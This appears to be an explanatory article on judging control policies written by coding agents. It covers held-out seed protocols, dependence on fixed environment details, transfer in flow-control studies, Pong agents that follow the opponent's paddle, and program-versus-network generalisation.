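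Some of these ranks depend on tiny differences, yet a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. For the four-legged robot Ant, Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by 990.1 to 989.6, and in CarRacing GPT-5.5 won by 604.1 to 602.3. The paper gives means without their spread, so readers can't tell whether either result would hold on another 32 seeds. The overall order of these top two models is more secure, since it would change only if they swapped ranks in at least three environments.

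Each result also comes from a single search. The held-out mean is a fair estimate of how well the resulting policy performs, but a second search by the same agent might produce a much better or worse policy. This matters most in environments where success depends on finding one good idea. In BipedalWalker, the other three agents had negative scores, while GPT-5.5 found a way of walking and scored 248.9, but it might or might not find it again in a second search.

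The paper does not compare scores on training cases with scores on held-out ones, so it reports no generalisation gap. On BipedalWalker, Wang and colleagues give GPT-5.5's best score during the run as 271, about 22 points above the held-out mean. They do not define that score, but it is probably the best validation mean, since their other progress curves use validation scores. If so, the difference reflects luck in which version was chosen, not fitting by the agent, which never saw the validation cases. It could also be ordinary noise. If single episodes had a standard deviation of 60 points, the difference between a 16-episode mean and a 32-episode mean would have a standard error of about 18 points.

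The maze environments allow a firmer conclusion. A solved maze scores at most 1, and a failed one scores 0. In DoorKey, where the player must find a key and open a door, GPT-5.5's policy averaged 0.986 on the 32 held-out mazes and Claude Opus 4.7's averaged 0.983. A single failure would have reduced the mean to 0.969 or less, so both policies solved all 32. With 95% confidence, each solves at least 91% of such mazes. The training score can't exceed 1 either, so it can be at most 0.017 higher than the held-out score. Successful maze policies in the benchmark build a map from what they see and search it for a route, so they don't need to memorise mazes.

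Wang and colleagues also use the hidden validation scores to judge single edits, counting an edit as successful if it raises the best validation score so far. In the 11 environments that mostly need tuning, 61% of GPT-5.5's edits to numbers within an existing program succeeded, compared with 21% for Claude Opus 4.7. Even if edits had no effect and scores varied only by chance, about a quarter of edits would set a new best in a run of seven, which is roughly how many GPT-5.5 made per environment. In a run of 16, roughly how many Claude Opus 4.7 made, about 15% would. GPT-5.5's success rate is therefore far above chance, while Claude Opus 4.7's is only a little above it.

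With 32 held-out cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is precise enough to distinguish a policy that walks from one that falls over, but not to rank two good driving policies. This precision is acceptable for a benchmark that averages over many environments, but someone who wants to publish or use one particular policy should run more cases.

### A protocol for one policy

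The following order keeps the final score free of selection bias if the person in charge, not the coding agent, controls the final seeds.

1. *Split the seeds.* Before the search starts, set aside separate ranges for development, validation and the final test, and decide how many seeds the final test will use. A pilot with an early version gives a first estimate of the standard deviation. It should also confirm that different seeds really produce different episodes, since in some Atari games they often do not.

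2. *Hide the final set.* The agent should see neither the final scores nor any trace or video from those episodes. Keeping the seed numbers in a file that the agent can open is risky, and so is using an obvious range such as 100 to 104, because an agent with its own copy of the simulator may run those seeds by chance. The safest method is to draw the final seeds at random from a very large range after the policy is finished. If the agent will produce several candidates, a separate program can choose between them on the validation seeds without telling the agent the results.

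3. *Freeze the code.* This covers everything that can change an action, including constants, data files, libraries and the episode limit. Simplification and rounding of constants belong before this step, because a shorter version is a new policy. The program should start every episode with an empty memory and be unable to write files, or it could learn from one final seed and use the result on the next.

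4. *Evaluate once.* The rules for crashes and timeouts must exist beforehand, so that nobody can drop an inconvenient episode later. If the result disappoints, the agent may go back to work, but anyone who tells it the scores turns the final seeds into development seeds. The next version then needs a new final set. Rerunning the same frozen policy on another set and publishing the better result would bring selection bias back.

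5. *Report every score.* A list of seeds with their scores lets readers calculate the spread, find the worst episodes and compare another policy on the same seeds. The report should also give the mean on the development seeds for the same frozen code, the number of versions tried, and the number of complete searches, including those that produced nothing worth testing.

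## Changes that new seeds do not contain

A good score on a final set of fresh seeds shows that a policy does well in one version of its environment. All those seeds share the same gravity, episode length and screen colours and, in a two-player game, the same opponent. If the policy relies on one of these features, running more seeds will not reveal that reliance, because no seed changes the feature. These fixed features are the "environment details" that *Learning Beyond Gradients* mentions.

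### Details that stay the same on every seed

Let θ stand for a detail that the seed does not affect, such as the strength of gravity, and let J(p, θ) be the true score of policy p while the detail has that value. If a tester changes the detail to θ′, the policy loses

drop(p) = J(p, θ) − J(p, θ′).

A policy *depends on an environment detail* if changing the detail lowers the policy's true score by more than the new conditions make unavoidable. Some changes make the task harder for everyone, so the tester needs a comparison, such as human players in both versions or a policy p′ revised for the new version. If p′ scores higher than p under θ′, then p fell short of an achievable score there by J(p′, θ′) − J(p, θ′).

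In the ball-catching game, suppose the ball always takes 20 steps to fall and the paddle needs six steps to reach either side. One program waits until step 12 and then moves under the ball, arriving at step 18, while another moves at once. Both catch every ball on every seed. If the designer shortens the fall to 15 steps, the waiting program is only halfway there when the ball lands. Its true score drops from 1 to 0, while the other still scores 1.

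| Failure | Score on fresh seeds | Score after the detail changes | Does the policy do the task in the original environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed overfitting | Falls | May fall or hold | Less well than its development score suggests |
| Test loophole | Holds | May fall or hold | No |
| Dependence on a detail | Holds | Falls | Yes |

The last two can overlap, because what counts as the task depends on what the designer intended. A policy that beats only one opponent may have found a loophole if the designer wanted to measure skill at the game.

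### Specialisation or fault

A policy can reasonably rely on a detail that will be the same wherever the policy runs. An engineer who tunes a controller to one pump may never need to use it on another. Weng's late-game rules for Breakout start at 432 points, so they would start at the wrong moment in a version with different brick values. That does not matter to someone who only wants a high score in the standard game.

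The dependence becomes a fault when someone cites the score to support a wider claim, or when the detail can change in use without anyone noticing. Weng's program for the four-legged robot Ant shows how much of a score may depend on such a detail. Its early versions only followed a walking rhythm, and the best score Weng gives for them is 3,162. Codex then added a planner, and the score eventually rose above 6,000, so about half of it came after the planner. At every step, the program tries dozens of small variations of its next movements in a local model of the robot's physics, carries out the first action of the best one and plans again. The forecasts should be good because the model and the environment use the same physics software. A real robot with heavier legs or a worn joint would behave differently from the model.

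How easily someone can adapt the policy also matters. *Code to Control* had a language model write controllers for only the standard version of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. It then ran the three best controllers unchanged, for up to 20,000 steps, under eight changes to the physics or the pipes. All three survived stronger gravity, added drag, a rise in gravity during the episode and a narrower gap. Where a controller failed, an automatic search refitted its numbers but left the rest of the code alone. This restored full survival in three of five cases and improved the other two. Refitting could not handle reversed gravity, because a bird that falls upwards needs a different program.

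So the same controllers contained rules that carried over, constants that needed adjusting and a basic assumption about which way is down. A user who can measure the new conditions and refit a few numbers may not mind the constants. But refitting requires scores from episodes of the changed game, and a robot that first meets the change while running does not have them.

### Thirteen flow-control problems

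Garnier and colleagues conducted the most extensive study of these questions for heuristic learning, using simulated fluid control. It covers 13 environments, six from the FluidGym suite and seven smaller ones from the BEACON suite. The tasks include reducing the drag on a cylinder with small jets, calming the waves in a falling liquid film and controlling convection in a fluid heated from below.

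For each environment, the coding agent had the same number of simulation steps as the neural networks it was compared with. It could stop a hopeless run early, but the steps it had used still counted. The rules limited controllers to public observations, rewards and actions, and excluded trained neural networks. They also forbade changing the simulator or copying it to look ahead, which would probably disqualify Weng's Ant planner.

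The agent then removed parts of the surviving controllers to test which ones mattered. In a turbulent channel, the controller subtracts a wall's average flow speed from the speed at each point on that wall and divides the result by the spread. Without this step, the score fell to between 0.02 and 0.05. Removing the term for speed along the wall reduced it to between 0.10 and 0.16. Both parts therefore matter in this channel, but the tests don't show that the controller works in others. A rule based on relative speeds probably has a better chance of doing so than one that uses fixed absolute speeds.

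The best program scored higher than the best neural network in eight of 13 environments, equalled it in two and scored lower in three. In the turbulent channel, the program cut drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the network. The choice of agent made a large difference. Average normalised scores on the seven BEACON environments were 1.13 for Codex with GPT-5.5, 0.98 for Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro.

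Garnier and colleagues do not report separate scores for held-out seeds. Such seeds are only one of several options in their validation stage, and the agent's ordinary evaluations used fixed seeds. The result of 10 out of 13 may therefore partly reflect overfitting to seeds, and readers cannot estimate how much.

### Longer episodes and faster flows

The study is more informative about changes that fresh seeds leave out. Episodes on the cylinder normally last 80 steps, but Garnier and colleagues also ran the finished controllers, unchanged, for 400. The network trained with PPO lost stability soon after step 80, while the program and a network trained with SAC, another standard method, stayed stable to the end. Running more 80-step episodes with fresh seeds would not have exposed this instability. The program had scored slightly below the best network in the normal test, so the ranking at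 80 steps predicted later stability poorly.

Garnier and colleagues conclude that the program found a feedback strategy that works beyond the original episode length. That is a fair conclusion for the cylinder, but two of the other published controllers are open-loop. The controller for a vibrating object in a flow stores 18 values and stretches them over the episode, normally 800 steps. If the episode were twice as long, it would run through the same values at half the speed, whatever the object was doing. The controller for mixing a fluid switches between two actions every 42 steps. The rules permit both because they restrict what a controller may read but do not require it to read anything.

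The mixing schedule may be sensible, because a stirrer can work well on a timer. The vibration schedule is more doubtful, since its timing depends directly on the number of steps. Garnier and colleagues report the extended test only for the cylinder, so the effect of a longer episode on either schedule is unknown.

They also moved controllers to harder versions of two flows. The Reynolds number is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a fluid, and flow is usually less steady when it is higher. The Rayleigh number measures how strongly heating drives convection.

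| Change | Unchanged controller | After further search |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinder, Reynolds number from 100 to 250 | −0.618 | 0.243 |
| Fluid heated from below, Rayleigh number from 80,000 to 400,000 | 0.497 | 0.694 |

The middle column measures how well the old policy performs after the change. The last column measures a new policy that the agent developed in the new environment, starting from the old code and the record of earlier trials. The paper's abstract states that controllers "transfer successfully". This is true of the code and trial record as a starting point, but not of the finished cylinder controller, whose score at the higher Reynolds number Garnier and colleagues call poor. A negative score doesn't prove that the controller did harm, since a program that scored −0.124 on the easier cylinder still did much better than no control.

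The paper gives no score for a search in the harder flow that starts from scratch, so the improvement in the last column could come from the old code, the old notes or simply more searching.

The published code, if it produced these scores, suggests how much the controllers changed between flows. The two heated-fluid controllers differ in one number, the share of the previous action carried over at each step, which is 30% for the harder flow and zero for the easier one. The two cylinder controllers differ in structure. The one for the lower Reynolds number adds up all the sensor readings with fitted weights, while the one for the higher Reynolds number uses the sideways force on the cylinder and keeps a running total of past values.

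For the falling film, the agent adapted a five-jet controller to ten jets. It kept the four measurements of the wave's shape and changed a few constants, such as the delay between measuring a wave and acting on it, which fell from 11 steps to 8. The weighting of the jets changed direction. The last jet acts at 81% of the strength of the first in the original, and at 130% in the new version. The measurements therefore seem to apply to the film in general, while the weighting was fitted to five jets. The code changed little, but the adaptation still took a fair amount of simulation, since the new controller overtook the best neural network only after about 500 episodes.

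Garnier and colleagues also tested the approach with fewer sensors, from 192 readings down to 12. The programs did about as well with 48 as with 192. However, the agent ran a new search for each number of sensors, so the result shows that it can write a controller for sparse data, not that an existing controller would still work if it lost sensors.

### Pong players that watch the opponent

Dependence on an opponent is harder to notice than dependence on an episode length. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the final score runs from −21 to 21. The computer opponent moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The paddle is usually at about the same height as the ball, so a player can estimate the ball's height by watching the opponent's paddle.

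*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested whether trained players do this, using altered Atari games introduced in *HackAtari* (2024). In one of them, called "lazy enemy", the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the player has hit it. The software makes this change by overwriting a few bytes of the console's memory. The ball moves as before, so a player who watches it should not be at a disadvantage.

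| Player | Original Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, from the screen | 19 | −15 |
| PPO, from the screen | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA, from the screen | 9 | 6 |
| Agent that receives object properties instead of the screen | 19 | −20 |
| Decision trees from a method called ScoBots | 16 | 17 |
| Humans | −15.2 | −12.2 |

The human players lost heavily in both versions but did slightly better against the lazy opponent, so the change did not make the game harder for people. DQN, PPO and the agent with object properties went from nearly perfect scores to clear defeats. Testing on new seeds would not have revealed this drop, because the opponent follows the same rule on every seed. AAArena's policies faced one fixed archive of opponents, so they might also fail against an opponent that behaves differently.

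These results fit the explanation that the players were following the opponent's paddle, but they don't quite prove it. A neural network may also fail because a situation is unfamiliar, and in normal play the opponent rarely stands still while the ball flies away from it. Changing a game's colours, without changing how any opponent behaved, had a similar effect. PPO's score fell from 391 to 4 in a recoloured Breakout and from 99 to −1 in a recoloured Boxing. To settle the question in Pong, a tester could move only the opponent's paddle in the player's input and see whether the player's paddle follows.

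Pictures of what a network attends to are less conclusive. For trained PPO players, they highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) studied a network that won over 95% of its Pong games, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the ball approached, the network paid little attention to anything but its own paddle. The paper interpreted this as a sign that the network was exploiting the game's determinism and had "overfit to the particular opponent". It did not test the network against a changed opponent, so it could not measure how many points the habit earned.

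Reading a program's code can answer part of the question directly. The Pong controller in *Code to Control* aims at the ball's current height plus five times its vertical speed. The language model added this formula in response to the paddle arriving late, and also reduced the distance at which the paddle stops moving from 8 pixels to 4. The score rose from −8 to 18. The formula does not use the opponent's position, so a lazy opponent should not throw off the controller's aim.

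Nie and colleagues had a language model revise a Pong program that also received the opponent's position, and the revised program too predicts where the ball will go. This is weaker evidence about what language models choose by themselves, because the starting code already contained instructions to predict the ball's position. The instructions also gave the horizontal position of the player's paddle as 140. A program that uses 140 as a fixed value in its calculation would misjudge the ball's arrival if the paddle were elsewhere.

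Newer software makes these predictions easy to test. *JAXtari* (2026) offers versions of Pong with a randomly moving opponent, with either paddle shifted sideways, and with a different background or player colour. Weng's screen-based Breakout program finds the ball, the paddle and the bricks by their colours, so it would probably fail in a recoloured game as badly as PPO did. The memory-based version reads positions from the console, so recolouring should not affect it.

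### Do programs generalise better than neural networks?

Four papers published between 2018 and 2021 concluded that policies written as programs cope better than neural networks with conditions they were not trained on. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the experiments and found that much of the difference came from the inputs the networks received and the behavior the reward encouraged.

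In the earlier work, networks trained on one track in a car-racing simulator all crashed when tested on others, while programs produced by a search procedure finished every track. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs were safer because they drove more slowly, so they trained new networks with half the reward for forward speed. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds, and the share of these networks that finished the new tracks.

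| Track | Programs | Networks, original reward | Networks, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The reward mattered, since the same kind of network now finished tracks where it had always crashed. But the percentages cover only networks that had learned to complete the training track, 13 of 30 for G-Track-1 and four of 15 for Aalborg. On G-Track-1, the programs were faster than the cautious networks and still finished both new tracks, so slow driving cannot fully explain their advantage there. On Aalborg, the cautious networks were faster than the programs and generalised equally well.

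Another experiment used Karel, a grid world in which a robot climbs stairs, escapes from mazes or moves markers. Networks that received the whole grid as input solved small mazes but scored 0 on mazes of 100 by 100 cells. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network only the cells around the robot and the robot's last action. It scored 1.00 in the large version of four of the five tasks, including the maze, while the earlier programs did so in only two. With this narrow view, a network can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. The narrow view was not enough by itself, since a network in the earlier work that had the same view but a more complex form of memory scored only 0.04 in the large maze.

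In the parking experiment, whether programs or networks generalise better depends on the measure. A car has to leave a space between two others, and the test spaces are tighter than the training spaces. The programs succeeded in 26% of training cases and 16% of test cases, and the networks in 86% and 18%. The programs generalise much better judged by the size of the drop, but the networks are slightly more likely to get the car out of a tight space. Someone who could first pick out the best policy would choose a program, because two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases and none of the 15 networks did.

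Rajabpour and colleagues think that programs do have an advantage over networks, but that the usual benchmarks fail to show it because those tasks don't require anything that is hard for networks to learn. Their own example is a maze with few walls, where the robot has to remember which cells it has visited. A language model wrote and revised programs for this maze, and after 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a textbook method for finding shortest paths. The program scored 1.00 on maps of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cells, while networks with a memory scored about 0.1 on both. The comparison is a proof of concept from a single search for programs, and it was not quite equal because, as the researchers acknowledge, breadth-first search assumes that the robot can jump between distant cells.

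The evidence from the altered Atari games is mixed. ScoBots' decision trees, which are close to readable programs, kept their Pong score, and the changes of colour that ruined PPO's performance didn't affect symbolic agents. But the agent with object properties, whose inputs were also readable, did worse than any other player against the lazy opponent, while IMPALA, a neural network, lost only three points. Readable inputs are evidently not enough to stop an agent from relying on the shortcut, and a neural network doesn't always rely on it.

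Rajabpour and colleagues suggest that programs often benefit from using few inputs, because fewer inputs contain fewer accidental patterns to pick up. Garnier and colleagues found something similar. When they gave their agent detailed measurements of the whole flow around the cylinder, its best program scored −0.333, compared with −0.124 for the one that used the ordinary sensors.

This explanation is less reassuring for programs written by coding agents than for the older ones. The programs in the four papers were written in small special-purpose languages, which limited what they could read and how closely they could fit the training conditions. A coding agent writes in Python, may use every available input and can add constants for as many rounds as its budget allows. Rajabpour and colleagues expect that the racing programs would also have stopped generalising if the search had been better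 at raising their training score, and a coding agent may be better at that.

A fair test would give programs and networks the same inputs and reward, then change a detail that both had relied on. The 400-step cylinder run comes close, since Garnier and colleagues kept the observations, reward and simulation budget equal. The program and one of the two networks stayed stable, so the choice between PPO and SAC mattered more there than the choice between code and a neural network.
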